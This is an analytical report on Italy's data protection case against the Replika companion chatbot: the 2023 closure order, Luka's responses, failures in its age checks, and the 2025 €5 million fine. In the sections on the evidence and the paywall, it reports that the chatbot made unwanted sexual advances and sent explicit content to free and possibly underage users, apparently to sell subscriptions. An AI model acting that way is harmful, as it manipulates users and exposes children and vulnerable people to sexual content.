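# Italy's data protection authority versus Replika: the 2023 order and the 2025 fine

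## Replika, the GDPR and the course of the case

Replika is a companion chatbot, a program that holds open-ended conversations with a user and plays the part of a friend or partner. Luka Inc., a San Francisco company, develops and runs it. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, and Luka blocked those users' access. The Garante conditionally suspended the order that June. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, and in May 2025 it announced a second inquiry into how the language model behind the chatbot was trained. A court challenge to the April decision was still pending in May 2026.

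The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR regulates what companies and public bodies do with information about people, and has no rules about companionship, flirtation or emotional dependence. But the Garante was alarmed largely by the chatbot's conversations, above all its unsuitable replies to children. Much of the case therefore consists of putting that concern in data protection terms.

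### What Replika was in early 2023

Luka launched Replika in 2017. In early 2023, users opened an account by giving a name, an email address and a gender. They could then set up the companion as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the urgent order that closed the service. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that ended the first inquiry, lists "therapist" as a fourth role. Users could write or talk to the companion.

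The basic service was free. Luka's revenue of around $2 million a month came from extras such as voice chats, according to *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, a Reuters story in Inquirer Technology. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* listed sexting among the features of the paid subscription and said many users came for a simulated romantic relationship.

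Luka's marketing had a more therapeutic tone. The app-store description, which the consultancy PwC quoted at the time, offered "a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". On its website and in the two main app stores, Luka presented Replika as a chatbot that could improve a user's mood and emotional well-being. Luka said it would help people understand their thoughts and feelings, track their mood, learn to cope with stress, calm their anxiety and work towards goals such as positive thinking and finding love. The Garante later cited these claims against the company, reasoning that a product designed to act on mood could increase the risks to fragile users.

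Replika ran on a large language model, which produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Silicon UK identified the model as a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Luka had tailored. Luka told the Garante in March 2023 that it designed proprietary models to answer users. These accounts could both be true if Luka began with GPT-3 and later moved to its own models, but they leave it unclear which model Italian users were talking to when the Garante issued its order.

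In a letter of May 2023, Luka explained how Replika generates replies. When a user sends a message, the model analyses the text and generates an answer from the latest messages in the conversation. Luka's database may also hold basic profile details, topics of conversation and the user's chosen interests. Luka called this use of the data "Chatbot Interaction", and called the use of material from chats to improve the language model "Model Development". Under data protection law, these are separate activities and each needs its own justification, even though a user would hardly notice the difference.

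### The Garante and the rules it applies

The Garante is an independent authority that supervises the handling of personal data in Italy and advises Parliament and the government on legislation. Its four-member board, with Pasquale Stanzione as president, took the April 2025 decision. When a matter is too urgent for the board to meet in time, the president may act alone, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its first available meeting, which must take place within thirty days. Stanzione used this procedure for the February 2023 order.

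Under the GDPR, "processing" covers almost anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, reading and deleting it. The controller is the person or company that decides why and how the data is processed, and it must be able to show that it complies with the regulation. Luka was the controller for Replika. Although Luka is based in the United States, the GDPR applied to it because the regulation also covers companies outside the Union that offer services to people inside it. Luka later argued that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead supervisor.

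A controller needs a legal basis for each thing it does with personal data. Article 6 lists six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interest, public interest and legitimate interest. Luka told the Garante that it relied on contract for Chatbot Interaction, because it could not provide the service a user had signed up for without handling that user's messages. It relied on legitimate interest for Model Development. Legitimate interest lets a company process data for its own ends if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary to serve it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The controller must choose a basis before it starts processing and tell users which one it has chosen.

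This duty to inform people is part of transparency. Articles 12 and 13 require a controller to explain, in clear language and in a place people can easily find, what it does with their data, why, and on what legal basis. It must also say how long it keeps the data, or how it decides how long, and whether it sends them outside the European Economic Area. Companies usually do this in a privacy policy, so successive versions of Luka's policy became evidence.

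Data minimisation, in Article 5, means that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Luka's position was that Replika was for adults only. A service meant for adults does not need any child's data, so a controller that lets children in is collecting more than its purpose requires. Article 25 adds protection by design, which means the controller must build safeguards into a service when planning it and keep them working while the service runs. Together the two articles allowed the Garante to treat a missing age check as a data protection failure.

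Three of the Garante's powers matter here. Article 58(2)(f) lets it limit processing, temporarily or permanently. Article 58(2)(d) lets it order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law, in a specified way and by a specified date. It can also impose fines, which for breaches of the basic principles can be up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

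The "temporary limitation" on processing amounted to closing Replika in Italy, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. Under Italian law, anyone who disobeys such an order also risks criminal punishment.

### Why a data protection authority acted first

The February order appeared to be the first official sanction against Luka anywhere, according to Silicon UK. It came from a privacy regulator mainly because the Garante already had a law that applied and a power it could use within days. Press reports of tests on the app prompted the case. After preliminary checks, the Garante opened the inquiry on its own initiative, without needing a complaint from an Italian user. The EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024, as the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025) notes, so there was no AI statute to defer to.

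In *Regolare il futuro*, a speech presenting the authority's annual report, Stanzione (2024) explained why the Garante had been able to intervene on ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and Replika. Data protection law governs the processing of personal data to train algorithms and make automated decisions, and Stanzione regards this processing as the core of artificial intelligence. Stanzione added that the special safeguards for minors' data had proved decisive in controlling under-fourteens' access to chatbot content, some of it sexually explicit.

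This account is partly advocacy. In the same speech, Stanzione argued that Italy should make the Garante its authority for the AI Act, and the Garante has since defended its claim to a role in AI as "not driven merely by power ambitions". Still, the point about powers is sound, because the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT within weeks of the Replika order, and in both cases the company took its service offline in Italy.

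It is harder to establish why no health or child-protection body acted earlier. One plausible reason is that Luka sold Replika as a companion that was good for users' mood, not as a treatment, which would have made it an awkward subject for a medical regulator. The Garante's remit shaped the case. It could rule on privacy policies, legal bases and age checks, but it had no mandate to decide whether an artificial friend helps or harms lonely people, and it made no formal finding on that question.

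### Timeline

Most of these dates come from the Garante's own account of the proceedings in its April 2025 decision.

- 2 February 2023: Stanzione signs urgent order no. 39, limiting the processing of data of users in Italy.
- 3 March 2023: Luka reports that it has blocked access from Italy through both the app and the website.
- 31 March 2023: Luka asks the Garante to lift the order.
- 6 April 2023: the Garante sends Luka detailed questions about how Replika works.
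- 26 April 2023: Luka asks a second time for the order to be lifted.
- 8 May 2023: Luka answers the questions and claims an establishment in the Netherlands.
- 31 May 2023: the Garante holds a hearing with Luka.
- 14 June 2023: Luka follows up the hearing with a letter offering further changes for Italian users.
- 22 June 2023: by decision no. 280, the Garante suspends the February order on six conditions.
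- 14 July 2023: Luka writes that it has met all six.
- 27 February 2024: the Garante serves notice of the alleged infringements; Luka does not reply.
- 10 April 2025: by decision no. 232, the Garante finds infringements, fines Luka and gives it thirty days to comply.
- 19 May 2025: the Garante makes the fine public and announces the second inquiry.
- May 2026: the Garante's website still describes a court challenge to decision no. 232 as pending.

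The published text of decision no. 232 has gaps where one would expect the passages on the fine. The €5 million figure comes from the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025 (*AI*) and from a notice by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities (EDPB's *AI*). The gaps are probably there because, according to a note on the decision, while the challenge is pending the Garante does not apply the additional penalty of publishing the order that imposes the fine.

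The note doesn't name the court or give the filing date, but it still seems to be current. After the Court of Rome upheld an appeal in March 2026 against the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority removed that decision from its website, but the Replika decision was still online two months later.

### Replika's return to Italy

Neither Luka nor the Garante appears to have published the date Replika reopened in Italy. By contrast, an OpenAI spokesperson announced ChatGPT's return on 28 April 2023, and newspapers reported it the same day, including the Cyprus Mail in *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023).

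The decision of 22 June 2023 allowed Luka to reopen Replika once it had met the conditions. The service was still closed three weeks later, when Luka wrote in its letter of 14 July that Italian users would see the new privacy notice, age gate and reporting tools "upon reactivation of the service". The Garante had asked to receive two of the required plans fifteen days before the planned reopening, so if the July letter counted as delivering them, Luka could have reopened at the end of that month at the earliest. There is no sign that it did so then. In a summary of its work in 2023, the Garante (2024) wrote that ChatGPT had reopened with more transparency and more rights for users, and in the next lines that it had imposed a stop on Replika, without mentioning a return. This is only weak evidence that Replika had not reopened, since a summary of a year's work leaves a lot out.

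By April 2025 the service was probably available again. The Garante's technical staff had recently examined the sign-up process and found that users could change their date of birth after registering, and could get around a refusal by browsing in incognito mode. The board then gave Luka thirty days to correct the age checks and the privacy policy, which was still available only in English. The order suggests that people in Italy were using Replika, because the Garante had claimed competence over Luka only for Italian territory. It does not prove this, since staff could have tested a version that ordinary Italian users could not reach.

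The published text of the April decision does not support commentary that describes it as a renewed closure. According to the text, the Garante had suspended the February 2023 order, and the measure it now imposes on Luka's processing is an order to comply, with no new limitation. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, a contributed article published by an association of privacy professionals, is one example of such commentary. Replika most likely came back to Italy without an announcement, at some point between mid-July 2023 and April 2025.

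## The regulator's case: from the emergency order to the €5 million fine

The Garante set out its case in two documents. Stanzione wrote the February 2023 order quickly, before Luka had offered a defence, and focused mainly on danger to users. The board's April 2025 decision, which drew on two years of letters and documents, is mainly about compliance. Several of the concerns in the order never became findings.

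### The evidence in the February 2023 order

Journalists had tested Replika and reported the results in detail. In the Garante's order, Stanzione concluded from their reports that the app had no filter for children and gave them replies that were "utterly inappropriate" for their stage of development. The order does not name the outlets or quote any of the conversations, so it does not show how bad the replies were or how hard the testers had to work to get them.

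The Garante checked part of this itself. It found that sign-up did not ask for an age, and that users could tell the chatbot they were underage without being blocked. These findings are the best evidence in the order because they concern how the product worked and do not depend on anyone's view of what is suitable for a child. Luka later disputed part of them, saying the app already had an age gate.

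The order also mentions reviews in the two main app stores, where several users complained of sexually inappropriate content. The reviews are weak evidence about children, because the order does not give the reviewers' ages and adults can also object to unwanted sexual messages.

Luka's documents were inconsistent about who could use the app. The app stores rated it for people over 17. The terms of service, last updated in September 2022, banned children under 13 and required anyone under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. The privacy policy of July 2022 mentioned only children under 13, and encouraged parents to supervise their children's internet use. The Garante found no evidence that Luka enforced any of these limits.

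### From the evidence to a closure

Stanzione argues in one sentence of the order that a product that affects mood is riskier for fragile users. The order cites no clinical study or injured user as evidence. The argument is still sensible as a precaution, because an app that promises to relieve anxiety will attract anxious people, and a bad reply may hurt them more than it would hurt someone who downloaded the app out of curiosity.

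The legal case depended more on the argument about minors' contracts. Luka's privacy policy left out essential facts about the processing, especially about the use of children's data, and Stanzione considered this a breach of Article 13. Because of these omissions, the Garante could not work out which legal basis Luka relied on. It could not be contract for minors, because under Italian law they cannot make a contract for a service like this one that involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data.

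This removed the most natural legal basis for a chatbot, and Stanzione did not go through the other five. Consent would be the obvious alternative, but Article 8 requires a parent to give or authorise it for younger children using online services, which in Italy means those under 14. A company that never asks users their age cannot know which of them need a parent's consent.

Stanzione extended the order to all users in Italy, citing the lack of any age check and the violations as a whole. An order covering only children would have been unworkable because Luka could not tell which users were children.

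Stanzione signed the order alone under the urgent procedure, and it took effect as soon as Luka received it. Luka had twenty days to report what it had done and offer any justification, so it could argue its side only after the order was in force. The order cannot show whether the board ratified it within the thirty days allowed, but the board probably did, because in June 2023 it treated the order as still in force and suspended it.

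### No legal basis identified

In its April 2025 decision, the Garante's board found three infringements, judging each by how Replika stood on 2 February 2023. Luka's later fixes could change what the board ordered it to do next, but they could not undo a breach. Luka had not replied to the formal notice of February 2024, so the only defence the board could consider was in the letters and documents from 2023.

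The board first found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data. In the privacy policy in force that day, Luka wrote that it processed data when necessary for the service, when the user had consented, or when "otherwise authorized to do so under the data protection laws". The board read the first two phrases as loose references to contract and consent, and pointed out that Article 6 lists legal obligation, not authorisation. Luka also did not link any of these grounds to a particular operation, so nobody could judge whether they were suitable, and it gave no basis at all for Model Development.

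Luka's best evidence was its data protection impact assessment, a company's analysis of the risks of its data processing. In it, Luka distinguished Chatbot Interaction from Model Development and discussed a legal basis for each. But the document had no date or signature, so it did not prove that Luka had chosen those bases before February 2023. Luka also named legitimate interest as the basis for Model Development without working through the three-step test it requires. The board added that users should find this information in the privacy policy, not in an impact assessment.

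The Garante found a breach of both Article 6 and the general principle of lawfulness in Article 5(1)(a). It relied on a binding 2021 decision in which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) held that a principle is broader than the specific duties that put it into practice. The EDPB was discussing transparency, and the Garante applied the same reasoning to lawfulness. It considered the breach serious enough to violate the principle as well as the duty, because a legal basis is essential to any processing and generative AI was a new technology.

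The board found that Luka had failed to *identify* its legal bases. It left to the second inquiry whether contract and legitimate interest could justify the processing. Press summaries often made the finding sound broader than it was. Insurance Journal (2025), which carried a Reuters report, wrote that Replika "lacked a legal basis".

This narrowness invites the objection that, if Luka's failure was that it did not state its legal bases, the board may have counted one transparency failure twice. Article 6 requires a legal basis to exist, while Article 13 requires the controller to tell people what it is. The board relied on EDPB guidance that a controller must identify the basis at the outset, and the GDPR also requires the controller to be able to prove that it complies. This answers the objection well for Model Development, because Luka had no dated record of a basis from before the order.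 It is less convincing for ordinary conversations, where Luka's policy did at least refer to processing necessary to provide the service.

### A deficient privacy policy

The board's second finding concerned transparency. Luka offered Replika in Italy but published its privacy policy only in English. The policy did not separate Chatbot Interaction from Model Development, so users could not learn from it that their chats might be used for both. It included no retention periods or criteria for setting them. In the policy, Luka told children under 13 not to submit data but did not tell those aged 13 to 17 that the service was closed to them. Luka explained that the reference to 13 came from a US federal law on children's online privacy.

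The board also found two statements in the policy misleading, and in both cases it used Luka's own letters as proof. One section described users' rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Luka told the Garante that Replika made no such decisions, so users who read the section could have wrongly concluded that it did.

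The policy's other statement was that users consented to the "transfer, processing, and storage" of their information in the United States. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that it made no transfers from Italy or the EU within the meaning of the GDPR, because it collected the data directly from users. The board concluded that the policy could mislead people about transfers.

The point about data transfers is the least persuasive part of the transparency case. In the same letter, Luka said that it stored personal data on Amazon's servers in the United States, so a user who concluded from the policy that their conversations would end up there would have been right. The policy was wrong only in the technical sense of "transfer", which generally means that one organisation sends data to another outside the European Economic Area. The omission of retention periods and of information about Model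 Development was more serious, because users could not have guessed these facts.

The board found that Luka had breached Articles 12 and 13 and, again, the principle in Article 5(1)(a). The breach of the principle rested on Luka's failure to explain so many essential points at once: the purposes, the legal bases, the storage and the transfers. The board did not indicate that any single omission would have been enough.

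### No age checks

The third finding was that Luka had no working way to keep children out. Because Luka described Replika as a service for adults, the board considered any children's data unnecessary, and its processing a breach of data minimisation. The board also found breaches of Article 25, on data protection by design, and Article 24, which requires a controller to take measures that match the risks of its processing. It inferred from the lack of any check or block that Luka had never assessed the risks of children signing up.

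European regulators have not agreed on a standard for age verification, and no method is certain to work. The board rejected this in advance as an excuse, saying Luka still had a duty to check, in particular, whether a user was legally able to make a contract. It based this duty on Stanzione's argument about minors' contracts, which he had used in 2023 to rule out a legal basis.

The board considered the breach especially serious because the children might have been under 13, the technology was new and the conversations were highly sensitive. It also cited cases of self-harm linked to the chatbot that foreign media had reported and that had come before courts. It did not name these cases or describe the chatbot's part in them, so outsiders can check little of this evidence. The board did not estimate how many minors had used Replika in Italy, and it did not need to, because Articles 24 and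 25 require suitable safeguards whether or not anyone has come to harm.

The minimisation argument depends on Replika having been for adults only, as Luka maintained during the inquiry and the board accepted. But the terms of service that Stanzione described in 2023 allowed users under 18 with a parent's permission. A fifteen-year-old with permission was therefore a legitimate user, whose data was not obviously excessive. The findings under Articles 24 and 25 are stronger, because a service that admits some teenagers on conditions needs to know its users' ages at least as much as one that admits none.

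### How the charges changed

The Garante's list of articles changed twice between the order and the decision.

| GDPR article | Order, February 2023 | Notice, February 2024 | Decision, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: basic principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6: legal basis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7: conditions for consent | No | Yes | No |
| 8: children's consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9: sensitive data | Yes | No | No |
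| 12: clear information | No | Yes | Yes |
| 13: what users must be told | In the reasoning only | Yes | Yes |
| 24: controller's responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25: protection by design | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the additions made the case more precise. Stanzione had already criticised the privacy policy and the missing age checks, and Articles 12 and 24 gave the board more exact rules to apply to both. In its final decision, the board dropped the charges about children's consent.

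The Garante's decision to drop Article 9 matters more for adults. The article generally prohibits using especially sensitive data, including data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It could plausibly apply to an app that invited people to discuss their anxiety and offered itself as a romantic partner, but Stanzione listed it without explaining how Luka had breached it. Luka replied in March 2023 that it did not collect such data, and that users who volunteered it had given explicit consent. The Garante left Article 9 out of the 2024 notice. In its published decision, it reports Luka's argument but does not accept or reject it.

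When it announced the fine, the Garante said it had confirmed the infringements alleged in February 2023. That was too broad, because the case no longer included Articles 8 and 9. In the decision, the board said it had confirmed only "the majority" of the infringements in the 2024 notice.

### The €5 million fine

The Garante has published the amount of the fine but not how it calculated it. The parallel case over ChatGPT supports the explanation that the court challenge caused the gaps in the text. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a judge ruled in March 2025 that OpenAI's appeal had automatically suspended the additional penalty in that case. The judge also suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine. It is unclear whether any court has suspended Luka's fine.

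2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), a post the data protection consultancy published the day after the announcement, reports that the Garante identified three aggravating factors in setting the fine: systematic disregard of basic requirements, a large number of affected users that included minors, and risks to EU citizens from Replika's international reach. The first two fit the reasoning that remains in the decision. The third is odd because the board claimed competence only for Italian territory. The post does not quote the decision's missing passages, so readers cannot tell whether its author had seen the calculation or was paraphrasing the GDPR's general criteria.

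Article 83(5) sets the maximum fine at the higher of two limits, which the law firm Allen & Overy gave as €20 million and 4% of turnover in *Garante restricts personal data processing by an AI chatbot*, its note on the 2023 order. At the $2 million a month that Reuters reported in early 2023, a year's turnover would be about $24 million, and 4% of that would be $960,000. The €20 million limit would therefore apply, and the €5 million fine was a quarter of it.

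This is an estimate, since the GDPR uses turnover from the financial year before the decision and Luka's 2024 figure does not appear to be public. The conclusion about the ceiling is still safe, because the 4% rule would matter only if Luka's turnover exceeded €500 million, more than twenty times the estimate.

If the maximum fine under Article 83(5) is €20 million, the €5 million fine was a quarter of it, not half, as *Key GDPR Fines in Mid-2025* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, states. It was half the €10 million ceiling in Article 83(4), which covers breaches of Article 25, but the board also found breaches of Articles 5, 6, 12 and 13, which carry the higher ceiling.

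The fine was heavy for a company of Luka's size. It was worth about $5.6 million when the Garante announced it, or nearly three months of revenue at the 2023 rate. OpenAI was fined three times as much, but its revenue was in the billions. The entry *Luka Inc* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks Luka's fine 16th of 543 from Italy.

According to the same entry, Luka could have halved the fine by paying within sixty days. Italian law offers this discount to companies that settle and comply with the regulator's orders instead of going to court, so Luka could have ended this part of the dispute for €2.5 million. The pending court challenge suggests that Luka turned the offer down.

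### What the case did for fragile adults

Stanzione closed Replika to protect two groups, children and emotionally fragile people of any age. The Garante still cited the protection of both groups in its summary of its work in 2023. The April 2025 decision mentions fragile adults only in passing, when the board criticises replies that were unsuitable for children "and, more generally, all vulnerable individuals". None of the three infringements depends on harm to an adult.

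Age checks still leave adults exposed to the features for acting on mood that Stanzione had called a risk. A lonely forty-year-old who has come to depend on Replika will pass any age check, however strict, and find the same companion as before. Better checks may even make the service look safer than it is for the adults who remain.

The best reply is that making Luka keep out fragile adults would have been worse, and that a data protection authority is badly placed to impose such a requirement. A company can at least try to verify a user's age. To identify fragile adults, Luka would have had to assess each user's mental state, which would mean collecting and analysing the sort of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. It would also have had to refuse a legal service to competent adults because of their emotional condition, and some of those adults may find the chatbot helpful.

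The case also benefited adults, because the findings on legal bases and transparency apply to users of every age. People who confide in a chatbot have a particular interest in knowing who keeps their words and for how long. One of the six conditions of June 2023 required a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies. In 2025 the board welcomed the resulting feature, although its staff could not find out what happened after a user made a report. The findings protect adults' data, but a clearer privacy policy will not do much for someone in distress.

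The reply explains why the Garante did not order Luka to screen adults, but not why the board left out questions it had the power to ask. Under EDPB guidance, which the board quoted, companies should consider "other vulnerable groups" as well as children when they design a service under Article 25. The board could have asked whether Luka had assessed the risks to anxious or isolated adults before promising to improve their mood. It could also have decided, under Article 9, whether confiding in a chatbot amounts to explicit consent to the use of health data. Either question would have stayed within data protection law and dealt much more directly with the adults the Garante had set out to protect.

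## Luka's answer, and whether its age checks worked

Luka did not answer the formal notice of February 2024 or ask for a hearing on it. Its position therefore has to be reconstructed from six letters it sent between March and July 2023, which the Garante summarised in its April 2025 decision.

### A service for adults

Luka's main argument was that it did not offer Replika to minors. It told the Garante that the minimum age was 18, and that it had given the app a 17+ rating in Apple's App Store because Apple had no higher rating. It said it had put all adult content behind a paywall, out of minors' reach. It also said its mobile app already had an age gate before the February 2023 order. An age gate is a screen that asks for a date of birth and refuses anyone whose answer makes them too young, without checking that the date is true.

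Luka also said it had trained its models to avoid inappropriate content, using open-source datasets made for safety research, and had built filters to recognise phrases associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter caught one, the chatbot was supposed to change the subject or point the user to self-help resources. The board did not determine whether these filters worked.

The app-store rating is weak evidence that Luka kept children out. It can block the app only on phones where parents have set limits, and a 17+ rating allows 17-year-olds, whom Luka said it excluded.

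Users' accounts contradict Luka's description of the paywall, although it looks like a better barrier. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported in March 2023 that some app reviewers said their companions had pushed them towards erotic roleplay, even though the reviewers were using the free version or had stated that they were underage. Reviewers quoted in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of complaints about Replika, described unsolicited sexual images and accused the company of using sex to sell the app. Nobody can verify individual reviews, but if these are right, Replika showed free users sexual content to advertise the subscription, and the paywall did not protect children.

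### Who could sign up on 2 February 2023

The Garante and Luka disagree about whether Replika asked new users their age on the day of the order. The Garante had found that it did not. Luka's reply concerned the mobile app, so both accounts could be true if the app had an age gate and the website did not. In its letter of 31 March 2023, Luka reported introducing an age gate on *all* its registration pages, which fits this reading because it suggests that some had lacked one.

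The board did not explore this possibility or explain why it rejected Luka's claim about the app. Luka could have supported the claim with a dated screenshot or an old version of the software, and the February 2024 notice gave it an obvious chance to do so. It produced nothing, so the Garante's finding is safer to accept. An age gate in the app would also not have addressed the Garante's other observation, that users who told the chatbot they were underage could keep talking to it.

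Luka's own terms of service are a bigger problem for its defence, because the September 2022 version admitted teenagers under 18 with a parent's permission. Luka updated the terms on 7 February 2023, five days after the order. The Garante does not record whether the update changed the age rule, but the older terms were in force on the date the board used to judge the case.

### The dropped charges on children's consent

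Luka's adults-only argument succeeded on one point. The 2024 notice had included charges under Articles 6, 7 and 8 over the legal basis for using children's data and the consent this might require. The Garante dropped these charges because Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors". It said the company therefore did not have to identify a legal basis for processing it was presumed not to carry out.

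The Article 8 finding fits only partly with the rest of the decision, but the board could clear Luka under that article and still find, without contradicting itself, that the company lacked proper safeguards. Article 8 applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child, which is different from meaning to serve only adults and failing to keep children out.

But the September 2022 terms did offer the service to teenagers who had parental permission. The board dismissed the privacy policy's reference to under-13s as a mistake and did not discuss the permission rule. It can hardly have overlooked the terms, because it cited the same version when it considered Luka's claim to have a Dutch establishment.

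The board's reasoning on Article 6 is harder to defend. The duty to have a legal basis also covers the data of people whom a service should have excluded. The board found a breach of data minimisation because Luka had systematically processed more data than it needed, including children's. It then dropped the consent charges on the presumption that Luka did not process children's data. The board probably meant that a company cannot be expected to choose a legal basis in advance for users it intends to exclude. That position is reasonable only if Luka intended to exclude children, and its terms are evidence that it did not.

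The adults-only argument did not get Luka off lightly, because it also supplied the premise of the minimisation finding.

### The six conditions of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the closure on six conditions. It gave Luka until 28 July to meet the first four. The other two required Luka to submit plans fifteen days before reopening and carry them out within fifteen days after reopening.

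| Condition | What Luka said in July 2023 | What the Garante found in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register and before they use the service | Added to the sign-up process | Improved, but only in English, with no retention periods and possibly misleading on transfers to the US |
| Put an age gate on all registration pages | Done | Users could change their date of birth afterwards without a check |
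| Add a cooling-off period, so that a refused minor cannot enter a different date | 24 hours, enforced through account details and a browser cookie | Did not work in private browsing; a new email address was enough |
| Give users an easy way to exercise their data rights | Done | No finding |
| Submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis | Users who identify themselves as under 18 must pass the age gate again | Reacted only to an unambiguous statement of being under 18 |
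| Submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies | Users can flag replies and give feedback | Flagging existed; its effect could not be determined |

In its July letter, Luka made promises about a product that nobody in Italy could yet use. The Garante's later tests are the only published check on those promises.

By April 2025 Luka had an age gate, a cooling-off period and a reporting tool, none of which the Garante had found in February 2023. In a new privacy policy dated 23 February 2024, Luka gave a legal basis for each use of data and stated that Replika was only for adults. The board was satisfied with the legal bases and ordered no further action on them.

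The Garante had complained in the February 2024 notice that the policy existed only in English, and fourteen months later this was still true. Translating it into Italian would have been the easiest remaining fix, and the difficulty of age verification or any other technical problem hardly explains the failure to do it.

### How the age checks failed

The Garante found that a child could get past the age gate by entering a false date of birth, then change it to the real one in the "My Profile" section. Luka did not check the new date, so the child could keep using the service even though Luka now held a date of birth showing that the user was a minor.

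A child could get around the cooling-off period by opening a private browsing window and using a new email address. Luka had designed the period for a child who enters a true date of birth, is refused and immediately tries an earlier one. For 24 hours, Luka was supposed to recognise the child by the account details and by a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser. A private window does not use the cookies from ordinary browsing, and a new email address changes the account details, so Luka could not tell that it had already refused the child. The Garante's staff found that even a fictitious address worked, which suggests that Luka did not make users confirm their email before completing registration.

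In March 2023, Luka told the Garante that it was working on automated language analysis to catch minors who were already using Replika. The system would flag users who were probably under 18 and shut them out until Luka had verified their age by "more robust methods". But two years later, the Garante found that the system reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and then just asked them to confirm that they were over 18. A child who talked about homework and a strict form teacher would not have triggered it, and a child who did trigger it could apparently continue by lying about their age.

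The Garante could fairly hold Luka to its offer to use language analysis, because Luka had made that offer as a reason to lift the order, before the Garante set its June conditions. Those conditions mentioned the technique only as a possible addition, and there is a case for keeping its use modest. Guessing users' ages from their conversations would require Luka to examine intimate chats for another purpose, and would sometimes lock out adults who write like teenagers.

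The Garante found that the effect of a report made through the reporting tool could not be seen, but it did not find that the tool failed. Luka may have used the reports to improve its filters, as it said it would, or may have ignored them. The board would have needed Luka's internal records to know which, because an outside test could not show it.

None of the repairs the Garante ordered would stop a child who enters a false date of birth at registration and never mentions being a child. The cooling-off period would not apply, the child would have no reason to edit the profile, and the language analysis would have little to work with. Any check that relies on what users declare about themselves has this limit, and the Garante had accepted such a check in June 2023 when it asked for an age gate rather than proof of age. It also required the gate only on registration pages. Minors who had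 opened accounts before the order, when the Garante found no age check, might therefore never have had to pass the gate unless Luka also applied it to existing users.

### The removal of erotic roleplay

Luka made a larger change to Replika in the same weeks that affected users everywhere. In early February 2023, companions stopped taking part in erotic roleplay and began changing the subject. Luka gave no notice, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic*.

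Luka's decision to filter Replika's content came at almost the same time as the Garante's order. Tong (2023), in the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, writes that Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, said the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or pressure from investors. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and limit the app to "PG-13 romance". She also said the filters had been in the works long before the order, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*.

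*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, a 2024 paper by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, gives the opposite account, that Luka removed the feature worldwide "in response" to the order. It cites Tong's reporting for this, although that reporting contains Kuyda's denial and no evidence against it.

Kuyda had an interest in denying the link, and The Decoder gave a good reason to suspect one, since other European authorities could have followed Italy and Luka could have faced fines in the tens of millions. But the company also had other reasons to act. Vice had reported in January 2023 that Replika was making unwanted sexual advances to users, and many large venture investors avoid anything close to pornography. Luka later used 1 February, the day before the order, as the date separating old users from new ones. If the new filters arrived that day, they came before the order, though Luka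 may have picked the date because it was the start of the month. The order may have hastened a change already planned, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the change.

Kuyda's claim that Luka never promised adult content is less convincing. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual roleplay once it realised this could bring in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Luka had lured users with sex, but acknowledged that it had briefly run advertisements for "NSFW" pictures. PC Gamer's writer had seen advertisements in late 2022 that offered "hot roleplay". Such advertising gave Luka more reason than most companies to know its customers' ages.

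### How users reacted

Many users responded as if they had lost a partner. Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" a companion named Lily Rose in the app. He told Tong that Lily Rose had become "a shell of her former self". Users on Reddit complained that Luka had "lobotomized" their companions, and a moderator there posted suicide prevention resources.

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users recruited through Reddit, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The researchers also found more signs of mourning and poor mental health in Reddit posts from after the update than in posts from before it.

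The comparison shows that the update upset people who post about Replika. It is weaker evidence about users in general, because the most attached and angriest users are the most likely to post. The posts are also not clinical assessments of distress. The researchers do not claim that their samples represent the general population.

The finding is awkward for the Garante all the same, because users in Italy suddenly lost the whole companion, not just the one feature that users elsewhere lost. Those most hurt probably included some of the emotionally fragile people Stanzione wanted to protect. In the order, he did not weigh this harm or consider a notice period. The danger to children might still have justified acting at once.

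### One policy, described in two ways

On 24 March 2023, in response to the protests, Kuyda let anyone who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version of the chatbot, Tong reported in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Later users would not get this option. Kuyda told users that the only way to make up for their loss was "to give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

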